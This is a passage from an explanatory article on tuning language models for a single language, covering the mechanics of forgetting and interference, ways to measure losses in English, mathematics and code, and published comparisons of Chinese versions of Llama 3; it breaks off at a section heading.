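# Tuning a language model for one language: what it costs in other languages and in programming

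## What does tuning a model for one language involve, and why might other abilities suffer?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats this to produce answers, translations or computer code. Current models handle dozens of languages, but some much better than others. To improve performance in one language, developers often take a finished model and train it further on that language. The language they want to improve is the *target language*, and the model before the extra training is the *base model*. The extra training changes the same numbers that the model uses for English, other languages and code, so a gain in the target language may bring losses elsewhere.

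The pieces of text are called *tokens*. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or, in scripts the designers made little provision for, a single byte. A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, used to calculate the probability of each possible next token from the tokens so far. Training adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, the average error in predicting the next token. The error on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed, so it is about 1.39 for a probability of one quarter, 0.69 for one half and zero for certainty. Researchers compare models by computing their loss on held-out text, which is text not used in training.

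In each training step, the software takes a batch of text and computes the *gradient* of the loss on that batch. The gradient lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Tuning a model for a language can take thousands of these steps.

### The stages of tuning

Tuning usually starts with *continual pre-training*, in which a finished model is trained further on large amounts of raw text, still with the task of predicting the next token. *Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026) describes a current example. The team, from an Abu Dhabi university and two companies, started from K2 Horizon, a family of six open models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, most of which had already been trained on about 22 trillion tokens. The main run added 201.5 billion tokens. Three quarters of these were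 what the team counts as the Arabic side, much of it machine-translated or synthetic because there is far too little natural Arabic text to fill the token budget. The last quarter was *replay*, text from the base model's original training, included to limit damage to its existing abilities. In the smallest model, the training loss fell from 2.81 to 1.54, which means that the typical probability of the right token rose from roughly 6% to 21%. Most of the fall came in the first 500 of 11,141 steps.

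A model trained only on raw text is better at continuing documents than at doing what a user asks. *Instruction tuning* addresses this by training the model on example requests and answers. For Jais 3, this stage used another 40.8 billion tokens, in 22 million examples. Adaptation can end there, and *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) divides the whole adaptation of a Slovene model into these two phases, training on raw text and instruction tuning.

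Larger projects often add two further stages. In *preference tuning*, the developers supply a better and a worse continuation, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The Jais team used this only to fix a problem left by instruction tuning, which had made the models prone to repeating themselves endlessly. A short round of preference tuning cut the average rate of such loops from 13.8% to 1.2%. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Jais 3 was trained this way on about 20,000 prompts (about 30,000 for the largest model), covering mathematics, code, instruction following and two exercises in Arabic grammar and vowel marking.

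Some stages of tuning can leave out the target language. Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes Japanese versions of OpenAI's two open models, made through continual pre-training on 400 billion tokens, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the raw text was Japanese web pages, but the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. The smaller model gained 13.0 points on questions about Japan and 23.3 points on an American mathematics competition. The larger one lost 8.6 points on an English test of graduate-level science, and the developers had not yet found out why. These scores combine the effects of all three stages, so they don't show how the Japanese text alone affected mathematics or science.

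In both projects, the base model had already been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The Swallow developers had to start there because OpenAI had released no earlier version. Starting this late puts more abilities at risk, because training on new raw text can weaken the model's ability to follow instructions as well as its command of other languages.

### Who tunes models this way, and why

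Universities, public institutes and companies all tune models for a single language. In November 2026 the telecoms group Orange released five models for Wolof, a West African language with about 16 million speakers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Orange releases Wolof AI models built on Alibaba's Qwen3, not Llama* that Orange fine-tuned the Chinese company's open models on public datasets machine-translated into Wolof.

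The most obvious reason to tune a model for one language is that it scores poorly in that language. To estimate what open models had trained on, Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, had each model generate 100,000 texts from an empty prompt and identified the languages. English made up a much larger share of these texts than of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that is about 40% English. Qwen3-32B solved 95.6% of a set of school mathematics problems in English, but only 77.6% when they were translated into Japanese and 74.4% in Swahili.

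Tuning an existing model also takes much less computing than training one from scratch. The largest Jais 3 model needed about one seventy-fifth as many tokens as its base model, but the main run still used 76,900 hours of processor time on Nvidia H200 chips. Most groups that care about a particular language don't have the resources to train a model of that size from scratch.

Researchers disagree about whether tuning an existing model gives better value for money than training one from scratch. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) found in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* that Swallow, their Japanese version of Meta's Llama 2, scored 8.4 to 17.4 points above Japanese models that other groups had trained from scratch. Takase and Honda compared a range of newer models and found no advantage for tuning. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm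 of the computing used on Japanese text, and tuned models followed roughly the same trend as the others. The trend fits loosely, explaining 57% of the variation, and the models came from different groups that used different training methods. Both findings could be true. In Takase and Honda's data, Japanese scores on mathematics and general exam questions tracked total computing in all languages. A developer who downloads an open model gets the benefit of its earlier training for free, but still has to pay for training on Japanese text to add knowledge found only there.

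A third motive for tuning is that some languages need more tokens than others to express the same text. A tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, keeps frequent strings whole and splits rare ones, so it cuts a language into many small pieces if that language was scarce in the text used to build it. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured this on parallel translations. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median African language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English, Amharic 7.4 times, and Bambara in the N'Ko script 8.92 times. Users pay more and wait longer when their text needs more tokens, and less of it fits in the limited number of tokens a model can take in at once. The worst-affected language gets only 11% of the usable context that English gets.

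*Vocabulary extension* addresses that problem by adding tokens for the target language. Llama 2's tokenizer split 猫, the Japanese character for cat, into three bytes, none of which means anything alone. Fujii and colleagues added 11,176 Japanese tokens to the vocabulary. Each token has its own weights at the model's input and output, and the team set each new token's starting weights to the average of those for the fragments it replaced. The same Japanese corpus then took 56.2% fewer tokens, with no harm to test scores except in summarisation. A newer base model can make this step unnecessary. K2 Horizon's tokenizer uses 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, compared with 4.17 for GPT-4's, and the *Jais 3* team left it unchanged.

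### Why a step on one language changes another

Call the target language A, and let B be any other language or ability. Write g_A for the gradient of the loss on A, g_B for the gradient of the loss on B, and η for the step size. A training step on A changes the weights by −η g_A. For a small step, the change in B's loss is B's slope times the distance moved, added up over all the weights:

ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

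The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If B is A itself, the product is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative, so the step lowers A's own loss. For a different B, the product can be positive or negative. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) derives both results for new and old knowledge, and *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the formula for pairs of languages.

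Suppose a toy model has two weights, with g_A = (1, 2), g_B = (1, −1) and η = 0.1. The product of A's gradient with itself is 1 + 4 = 5, so A's loss falls by 0.5. The product of the two gradients is 1 − 2 = −1, so B's loss rises by 0.1. The step moves the first weight by −0.1, which on its own would lower B's loss by 0.1, but it also moves the second by −0.2, which raises B's loss by 0.2.

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines *transfer* and *interference* by the sign of this product. Transfer is when the product is positive, so training on one thing improves the other. Interference is when it is negative, so training on one worsens the other. The relation runs both ways, so in the toy model a step of the same size on B would raise A's loss by the same 0.1.

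Real models behave much as the formula predicts, at least over short training. Yang and colleagues had small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models answer exam questions, trained them on the ones they got wrong, and then retested them on the ones they had got right. On a broad general-knowledge test, the largest Qwen model went from right to wrong on 36% of the questions with the most strongly negative products, against 0.9% of those whose products were negative but close to zero. The contrast was usually this sharp, although it nearly disappeared in one of the twenty combinations of model and test (a Llama model on medical questions). About half to three quarters of the weights behaved like the second weight in the toy model.

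That experiment was about facts, but Hoang and colleagues studied languages. They fine-tuned models on eight at once, including English, Chinese, Bengali and Swahili, and tracked the gradients of every pair. In Llama 3 8B, the gradients varied widely and often opposed each other. In Qwen3 8B, which started out better at most of these languages, they mostly agreed, with occasional sharp conflicts. How much two languages conflict therefore depends a lot on the model. It also depends on how closely related the languages are, since *Gradient Vaccine* (2020) found that related languages have more similar gradients in translation models.

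The formula describes only one small step. Over thousands of steps the gradients change, and the usual training software rescales the step for each weight, so the formula gives a tendency rather than a forecast. A finished model is also near a low point of the loss on the kinds of text it was trained on. There g_B is small, so the curvature that the formula leaves out matters more, and almost any change to the weights raises that loss.

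A model's loss in a language can also improve while its ability in that language declines. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing without Forgetting*, gave Google's Gemma 3 4B continual pre-training on 32 languages together. In the Slavic languages among them, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) improved from 7.66 to 6.41, but its accuracy on reading-comprehension questions fell from 71.9% to 61.9%.

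### Three things that people call a trade-off

*Forgetting* is a decline in an ability the base model had, caused by later training on something else. It results from the order of training and can happen even when the model has room for both abilities. In the toy model, a step on A alone raises B's loss, but a step along the average of the two gradients, (1, 0.5), lowers A's loss by 0.2 and B's by 0.05. Detecting forgetting requires comparing the tuned model with its own base model.

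*Competition for capacity* can arise even when all the languages are in the training data from the start. A model has a fixed number of weights, and past some point each added language may leave the others worse off than they would be in a model of the same size trained on fewer languages. This is called the curse of multilinguality. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), which studies models that restore standard spelling, lists three possible causes: fewer effective weights per language, less training on each language under a fixed budget, and interference. Its experiments could not separate them. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the effect to finite model size and to mixtures that give too much weight to poor-quality data, not simply to the number of languages.

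The remaining sense concerns *effort*. Computing time, text and staff that go into one language are not available for another. A tuned model may score the same in English as its base model, even though the same budget could have improved its English, its code or a language that nobody chose. If Takase and Honda are right that cultural knowledge depends on the computing spent on each language, this trade-off remains even when tuning does no damage. Orange's plans are a small example. In 2024 the company announced text models for Wolof and for Pulaar, another West African language. The Wolof models are out, but Constantin reported that Pulaar has moved to the company's speech projects, where three other languages come first.

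## How can the cost to other abilities be measured?

To measure forgetting, developers test the base model and the tuned model with the same questions, prompts and scoring. They should choose which abilities to test before training starts, because a loss that nobody tests for goes unnoticed. According to *CapTrack* (2026), which proposes a broad set of tests for forgetting, most earlier studies covered only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use. For a model tuned for Ukrainian, a sensible list would include Ukrainian, English, mathematics, code and instruction following, as well as some languages close to Ukrainian, such as Polish, and some far from it, such as Swahili.

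### Gain, change and retention

Let S_A be the score in the target language A, and S_j the score on another ability j. The basic quantities are:

gain = S_A(tuned) − S_A(base)

change_j = S_j(tuned) − S_j(base)

retention_j = S_j(tuned) / S_j(base)

If tuning raises the Ukrainian score from 50 to 62 and lowers the English score from 80 to 76, the gain in Ukrainian is 12 points, the change in English is −4 points, and the retention of English is 76/80, or 0.95.

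Retention lets readers compare tests with different scales, but it can understate losses on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. In *MuBench* (2025), Han, Zhang and colleagues tested open models on questions translated into 61 languages. On general-knowledge questions with four options, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B averaged 29.77%. Sailor2-8B, a model for Southeast Asian languages built from it, averaged 28.25%, a retention of 0.95. But guessing would score about 25%, so the margin above guessing fell from 4.77 to 3.25 points, a retention of 0.68.

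*Backward transfer* is a related measure from research on models that learn T tasks one after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, tested their model on all T tasks after it finished each one. With R_{i,j} as the accuracy on task j after training on task i, they defined:

BWT = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (R_{T,i} − R_{i,i}), summed over i = 1 to T − 1

Each term in backward transfer compares the final accuracy on an earlier task with R_{i,i}, the accuracy just after the model learned it. A negative average means forgetting. The original tasks were small image-recognition problems learned in a fixed order, whereas a language model learns English, mathematics and code more or less together. For language tuning, the base model's score is the natural substitute for R_{i,i}, and backward transfer becomes the average of change_j over all abilities except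 the target.

An average can hide losses that are offset by gains elsewhere. For example, a loss of 4 points in English and a gain of 4 in mathematics give a backward transfer of zero. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that this also happens within a single test, where remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right.

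Guessing also produces some of these flips. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right both before and after tuning, but 10% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 10% go from wrong to right. If it guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know the answer, it guesses on 40% of the questions each time, getting 30% wrong and 10% right by luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that luck before tuning and errors after it are independent, so they would expect 10% × 30% = 3% of the questions to flip from right to wrong by chance and would count the other 7% as forgetting. That assumption is doubtful, because a model probably guesses on many of the same questions both times. If it guesses on exactly the same ones, three quarters of its lucky answers turn wrong, which is 7.5% of all questions and leaves 2.5% to count as forgetting.

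Retention means little unless developers also report the gain in the target language, since a model with no extra training retains 100% of its abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports both. Llama 2 7B kept over 94% of its original score on a test of learning from examples in the prompt when the new training text included some English. Including English didn't lower the loss in the target language any further, but it improved results on target-language tasks in every case, by more than 7 points for the larger Llama 2 13B in Basque, so the high retention did not come from learning less.

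### Loss after a change of vocabulary

A test of a few hundred questions gives a coarse score. Loss on held-out text is finer-grained because every token adds a measurement, but loss per token is misleading when the vocabulary changes. Suppose the base model splits a word into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss on the word is 1.94 in total, or 0.65 per token. The developers then add the whole word to the vocabulary, and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144. The model predicts the word exactly as well as before, and the total loss is still 1.94, but loss per token has tripled because the word is now a single token.

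The usual remedy is to divide the total error by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion, in which dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 turns natural logarithms into bits:

bits per byte = (loss per token / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

A loss of 2.0 nats per token equals 2.89 bits per token, or 0.72 bits per byte if the average token is 4 bytes long. If vocabulary extension lengthens the average token to 6 bytes and the loss rises to 2.7 nats per token, the model has improved, because its loss per byte has fallen to 0.65 bits. Some teams use a different common denominator. *ChocoLlama* (2024), which presents a family of Dutch versions of Llama, divides by the number of tokens that the original Llama 2 tokenizer would have produced.

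Bits per byte also measures improvement in one language and decline in another in the same unit. In *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, Chaudhary (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B further on 1 GB of Nepali and 1 GB of English. With the original tokenizer, Nepali improved from 0.766 to 0.471 bits per byte, a 38% reduction. English worsened by 1% to 2%, from 0.788 to between 0.798 and 0.804 depending on the tokenizer, even though half of the training text was English.

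Scoring details can matter as much as the unit. Chaudhary first scored the Llama models by putting a beginning-of-text marker before each text, but the models had never seen that marker during the extra training. With this marker, adding Nepali tokens appeared to worsen the Nepali score by 0.060 bits per byte compared with leaving the tokenizer unchanged. When he used the marker that had separated documents in training, the difference shrank to 0.012, and a new run with consistent markers confirmed the smaller figure.

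Bits per byte depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although researchers often describe it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated it for models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. These models should score the same, but their scores depended on the size of the vocabulary. The best size was about 24,000 tokens for English, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Changing the vocabulary can therefore change the score before the model learns anything. *Paloma* (2023) notes that the measure is also inexact because it counts only one way of splitting a text into tokens, although the model gives some probability to other splits that produce the same text.

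A more practical limit is that bits per byte only weakly predicts test scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 models with the same design and training documents but different tokenizers. Bits per byte on solutions to school mathematics problems explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on those problems, and it did no better for code. A multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model rates most likely. Bits per byte also depends on how likely the model is to answer in the expected form, and that part accounted for most of the differences between tokenizers. Developers who change the vocabulary therefore need to measure test scores as well as loss.

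Comparing bits per byte between languages raises a separate problem, because scripts differ in how many bytes they need. A letter of the Devanagari script, used for Hindi and Nepali, takes three bytes, while an unaccented Latin letter takes one. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, measured models with 54 tokenizers in 31 languages. Language accounted for 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte. They consider bits per sentence, calculated on translations of the same sentences, fairer for comparing languages. Switching to that unit changed which language was most sensitive to the tokenizer. Comparing one language before and after tuning avoids the problem.

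Loss can also miss forgetting when a model gets better at some of the held-out text and worse at the rest, because its average loss may not change. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) deals with this by treating the base model's prediction as the right answer for each token and computing the tuned model's loss against it. This picks up changes that cancel out in the ordinary loss, but it penalises any departure from the base model, even when the tuned model corrects a mistake.

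### Which runs to compare

A difference between the base model and the tuned model does not show that the new language caused it. Any further training can change a model, for instance because the developers raise the step size again or use text of lower quality than the original. To separate these effects, they need comparison runs that share the same settings. The English scores in this example are invented:

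| Model | English score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 80 |
| Same extra training, without the target language | 77 |
| Same extra training, all in the target language | 74 |
| Same extra training, target language plus replay | 78 |

Of the 6 points the model loses in total, 3 come from further training itself, since the model loses them even without the target language, and the other 3 come from the language. Replay recovers 4 of the 6 points. But if the total amount of text stays fixed, replay replaces some of the target-language text, so the developers have to check how it affects the gain in the target language.

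Few projects do all these runs. The Swallow developers, for example, published no such series. Projects most often leave out the run without the target language, which is the only comparison that isolates the effect of the language.

"The same training" can mean the same documents or the same number of training steps, and the choice can change which model looks better. Chaudhary compared the standard method of adding Nepali tokens to the vocabulary with one that also repaired a rule for splitting words. The repaired tokenizer split the text into fewer tokens, so the same documents took 26% fewer training steps. On the small Qwen3-0.6B, the repaired version was worse by 0.012 bits per byte when both models had read the same documents once. It was better by 0.010 when both took the same number of steps, which meant that the repaired version read about a third of the text again. Developers should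 say whether they matched the documents or the computing.

When a model learns all its languages together from the start, there is no earlier base model to compare it with. *Interference Matrix* (Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a model trained on two languages with one trained on a single language. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bilingual Transfer Score, which compares how much training the two kinds of model need to reach the same loss.

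### One pair of scores or a whole curve

Suppose one training method gains 10 points in the target language and loses 2 in English, while another gains 14 and loses 5. These figures don't show which method is better, because the first may have stopped earlier. If a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the first method gains 14 points and loses only 3, the first method is better. Developers can compare methods by plotting points lost against points gained for several checkpoints or mixture ratios, then checking which method loses less at the same gain.

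Chaudhary provides two points on such a curve for Qwen3-0.6B. At a small step size, Nepali improved from 0.852 to 0.501 bits per byte with the original tokenizer, and English improved slightly, from 0.873 to 0.862–0.864 across the three tokenizers. Tripling the step size improved Nepali only a little further, to 0.479, but left English at 0.875–0.879, worse than in the base model.

The loss of an ability can also grow and shrink during training. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, the ability to learn from examples collapsed when the model was trained without English, then slowly and partly recovered. Individual answers are even less stable. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B at eight checkpoints during reinforcement learning and found that its answers to olympiad problems often switched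 between right and wrong. Averaging the scores of a few neighbouring checkpoints gives a steadier measurement than using only the last one.

### Is the fall larger than chance?

Suppose a developer tests a model on 164 programming problems, the same number as in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises. The base model solves 43 (26.2%) and the tuned model solves 37 (22.6%), so the retention is 0.86.

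Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that it might have contained. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error, the typical size of the error due to this sampling, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.262 × 0.738/164) ≈ 0.034

That is 3.4 points, nearly as large as the 3.7-point fall. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of problems, the standard error of their difference would be 4.7 points.

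Since both models attempted the same problems, the developer can estimate the difference more precisely by comparing their results problem by problem. Suppose the tuned model fails 10 problems that the base model solved and solves 4 that the base model failed. The two models have the same outcome on the other 150. The standard error of the paired difference is 2.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.1 points to a gain of 0.8.

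With so few changes, an exact test is safer. If tuning had no effect on programming, each of the 14 changed outcomes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. The probability of 10 or more losses is:

(1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 1,471 / 16,384 ≈ 0.09

The numbers in the bracket give the number of ways to get 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 losses. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the probability to about 0.18. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test does not establish a fall.

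This result also doesn't show that the model kept its programming ability, since the data are still compatible with a loss of 8 points. By Miller's formula for the number of questions needed, the developer would need roughly 490 problems, three times as many as HumanEval has, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like this one. Having the model answer each problem several times also makes smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

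Developers who want to show that tuning preserved an ability have to decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then check that the whole confidence interval stays within that margin. Chaudhary set a margin of 0.01 bits per byte before comparing his tokenizers on Nepali. With a margin of 3 points, the result in the programming example would be inconclusive.

These calculations account only for chance in which questions the test includes. Training again with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the data, gives a slightly different model. In Chaudhary's experiments, second runs differed by about 0.003 bits per byte or less, which was small compared with most of the effects. A project with only one training run can't know whether its own variation is that small.

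### Testing many languages at once

If a developer tests 60 languages and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, about three will appear to have changed even if none has. A common correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Meister and colleagues use. It ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than (k/m) × 0.05. The developer then reports the k languages with the smallest p-values as changed. On average, at most about 5% of the reported changes should be false alarms. With 60 languages, the p-value threshold is about 0.0008 at rank 1 and 0.0083 at rank 10.

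Testing many checkpoints or mixture ratios creates the same problem. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on the same 1,497 exam questions, and argues that their rankings hold up only if the analysis compares the models question by question and corrects for the number of comparisons. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

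A problem that is hard in one language tends to be hard in others, so ten translations of a question don't count as ten independent questions. Miller measured the effect on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62, about the same as for 700 independent questions.

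Pooling languages can increase precision, but it can also mix opposite results. Ahuja and Blevins reported results separately for trained and untrained languages and for each direction of translation. Their joint training on 32 languages raised translation from related third languages into English from 31.8 to 51.3 on a score that measures overlap with reference translations. Translation from English into those languages rose only from 34.4 to 34.6. An average of the two directions would have shown a gain of about 10 points and hidden that the model had hardly improved at writing the third languages.

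### Choosing the questions

Translated tests give a model the same questions in every language, so they can show in which languages it has lost the most ability. Han and colleagues built MuBench from twelve English test sets covering general knowledge, common sense, science and logical inference. GPT-4o translated the questions, translated them back into English and rated how much of the meaning had survived. Human raters then checked samples in 15 languages. In a comparison with a human translation of the same exam, quality was similar in most languages, but the Chinese version of MuBench preserved the meaning less well, scoring 3.85 out of 5 against 4.31 for the human translation.

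The team also removed questions that depended on a particular culture, dropping each one from all 61 languages to keep the sets aligned. This makes comparisons fairer but removes some of the material that best shows the benefit of tuning. A model tuned on Japanese text may have learned a great deal about Japanese schools and local history that no translated American exam covers.

Tests written in the target language can measure this kind of knowledge. Han and colleagues name CMMLU for Chinese, ArabicMMLU for Arabic and INCLUDE for a range of languages. But the questions differ between languages, so a model may score 60 in one language and 50 in another only because the second exam is harder. It works best to measure the gain from tuning with native questions and the losses in other languages with translated ones.

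Small models have to be tested on easier material. Meister and colleagues found that their models, with about 1.3 billion weights, scored near chance on two multilingual tests of common sense. MultiBLiMP (2026) did show differences between them. It tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an almost identical ungrammatical one. The table compares what the main kinds of test can show.

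| Test set | Contents | Can detect | Will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuBench (2025) | Twelve English test sets translated into 61 languages | Uneven losses across languages | Local knowledge |
| BenchMAX (2025) | Ten tasks in 17 languages | Large losses across varied skills | Small losses, since it has few questions per language |
| CMMLU, ArabicMMLU, INCLUDE | Questions rooted in particular languages and cultures | Gains and losses in local knowledge | Whether one language lost more than another |
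| MultiBLiMP (2026) | Pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | Loss of grammar, even in small models | Loss of knowledge or reasoning |
| FLORES+ | The same sentences in over 200 languages | Worse prediction or translation of ordinary text | Loss of mathematics or code |

Sailor2 shows how MuBench can be used and why its results need careful reading. Han and colleagues describe a broad decline from Qwen2.5-7B to Sailor2-8B and suspect that training on Southeast Asian languages harmed the others. Average scores across languages fell on five of the eight test sets in their main comparison. Four fell by 1.1 to 1.5 points, and the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell by 12.6. The score for factual knowledge rose by 4.2 points. The team gave the models an explicit question with ten worked examples only on the test with the large fall. On the others, a model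 was correct if it gave the right completion a higher probability than the wrong ones. The large fall may therefore reflect a weaker ability to use instructions and examples, and without a comparison run nobody can say how much of it the training on Southeast Asian languages caused.

MuBench offers each question in several formats, so developers can check whether the prompt format affects the score. One format gives instructions in the language of the question, and another gives them in English, which many models follow better. If the score falls after tuning only with English instructions, the model has probably kept its knowledge of the subject. A developer who tests the base model in one format and the tuned model in another cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of the prompt.

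Han and colleagues also propose measuring *consistency*, the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in two languages, whether right or wrong. A drop in consistency between English and the target language could show that the model's knowledge now differs more between the two. But high consistency can be meaningless. Google's Gemma 3 1B gave the same answer across languages 86% of the time on the sentence-inference test, but its accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three options. It presumably chose the same option almost regardless of the question.

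*Contamination*, the presence of test questions in the training data, can distort both the measured gain and the measured loss. If the target-language text contains translated test questions, the gain will look too large. If the base model had memorised answers to a famous English test, a later fall in its score may mean only that it has forgotten those answers, not that it has lost ability. Translating a well-known test does not remove the problem, since the English originals have been online for years. Chaudhary removed every training document that shared a run of ten words with his translation test. This catches copies but not paraphrases, and it doesn't address what the base model had already been trained on.

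Multiple-choice tests also can't show whether a model still answers in the right language, because it never has to write a full answer. A tuned model might understand a question in French but reply in Japanese. Developers can detect this by asking open questions and running a language identifier on the replies, and they should report the share of replies in the requested language separately from their quality. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) shows that the way a language is requested can affect translation quality. When the researchers trained a small Qwen2.5 model to translate with a special token in place of a written instruction naming the output language, its score on COMET, an automatic quality measure, fell from 65.3 to 60.9 in languages missing from the training.

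## What has tuning for Chinese done to scores in English, mathematics and code?

Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) mostly on English text, and several groups in China and Taiwan then trained them further on Chinese. Some of these models lost much of their ability in mathematics and programming, while others kept it or improved. The groups used different text, sizes of training steps and amounts of training, so comparing their results gives some idea of what causes the losses.

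### Two Chinese versions of Llama 3

HFL, a Chinese research laboratory, made *Llama-3-Chinese-8B* by further training Llama 3 8B on 120 GB of Chinese text. It used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In *A Practice of Post-Training on Llama-3 70B* (2024, last revised April 2026), Xi, Wu and colleagues compared this model with Llama 3 8B and with their own Chinese version, made at the carmaker Geely.

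| Test | Contents | Llama 3 8B | Llama-3-Chinese | Geely's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 49.4 | 50.5 | 51.1 |
| MMLU | English exam questions in 57 subjects | 66.9 | 61.1 | 66.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 54.4 | 38.0 | 54.9 |
| HumanEval | Python exercises | 26.2 | 9.8 | 26.8 |

Llama-3-Chinese gained 1.1 points on the Chinese exams but lost 5.8 on the English ones and 16.5 each in mathematics and programming. It solved 16 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 43 for the base model. Even if the two models had been tested on unrelated sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, so the choice of problems can't explain the fall in the programming score.

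Part of it might be due to testing conditions, because Xi and colleagues tested the base model themselves but copied the scores of Llama-3-Chinese from its developers, who may have used different prompts or scoring. In *Towards Effective and Efficient Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on both models, which makes their comparison fairer. They also tested two other models built from Llama 3 8B. One is MAmmoTH2, which another group trained on science and mathematics exercises collected from the web. The other is Llama-3-SynE, their own Chinese version.

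| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama-3-Chinese | MAmmoTH2 | Llama-3-SynE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 49.4 | 50.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 51.0 | 51.2 | 45.9 | 57.3 |
| MMLU (English exams) | 66.6 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| SAT-Math (multiple choice) | 38.6 | 36.8 | 41.4 | 43.6 |
| MAWPS (simple word problems) | 89.3 | 0.6 | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.4 | 0.8 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
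| MATH (competition problems) | 16.2 | 3.6 | 34.1 | 28.2 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 36.6 | 9.8 | 17.7 | 42.1 |
| MBPP (Python) | 47.0 | 14.8 | 38.8 | 45.6 |

These results confirm that Llama-3-Chinese lost programming ability. Its HumanEval score is the same as in the first comparison, but the base model solves 60 problems here instead of 43, so the loss is larger. The loss in English is smaller, at 2.5 points. The two laboratories' HumanEval scores for the same unmodified model differ by 17 problems, which is more than the improvement either reports for its own version.

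The mathematics scores need a different explanation. Most likely, the tuned model often failed to write its answers in the form that the scoring program expected, at least with Chen and colleagues' prompts. It failed nearly every problem in MAWPS, yet under one set of conditions it solved 38% of GSM8K, which is much harder. On SAT-Math, where it only had to choose an option, it lost less than two points. It is hard to tell from these scores how much mathematical ability the model lost.

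Nobody published a matching run of Llama-3-Chinese without the Chinese text, so that text may not be the only cause of the fall in its programming scores. MAmmoTH2 is only a rough substitute for that run, because it learned from exercises and Llama-3-Chinese from raw text. MAmmoTH2's training was not meant to improve its Chinese, and its scores on the Chinese exams fell by 3 to 5 points. Its HumanEval score also fell, from 60 problems to 29, so a large fall in programming scores can evidently follow from training on other material too.

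### Did Geely's model change at all?

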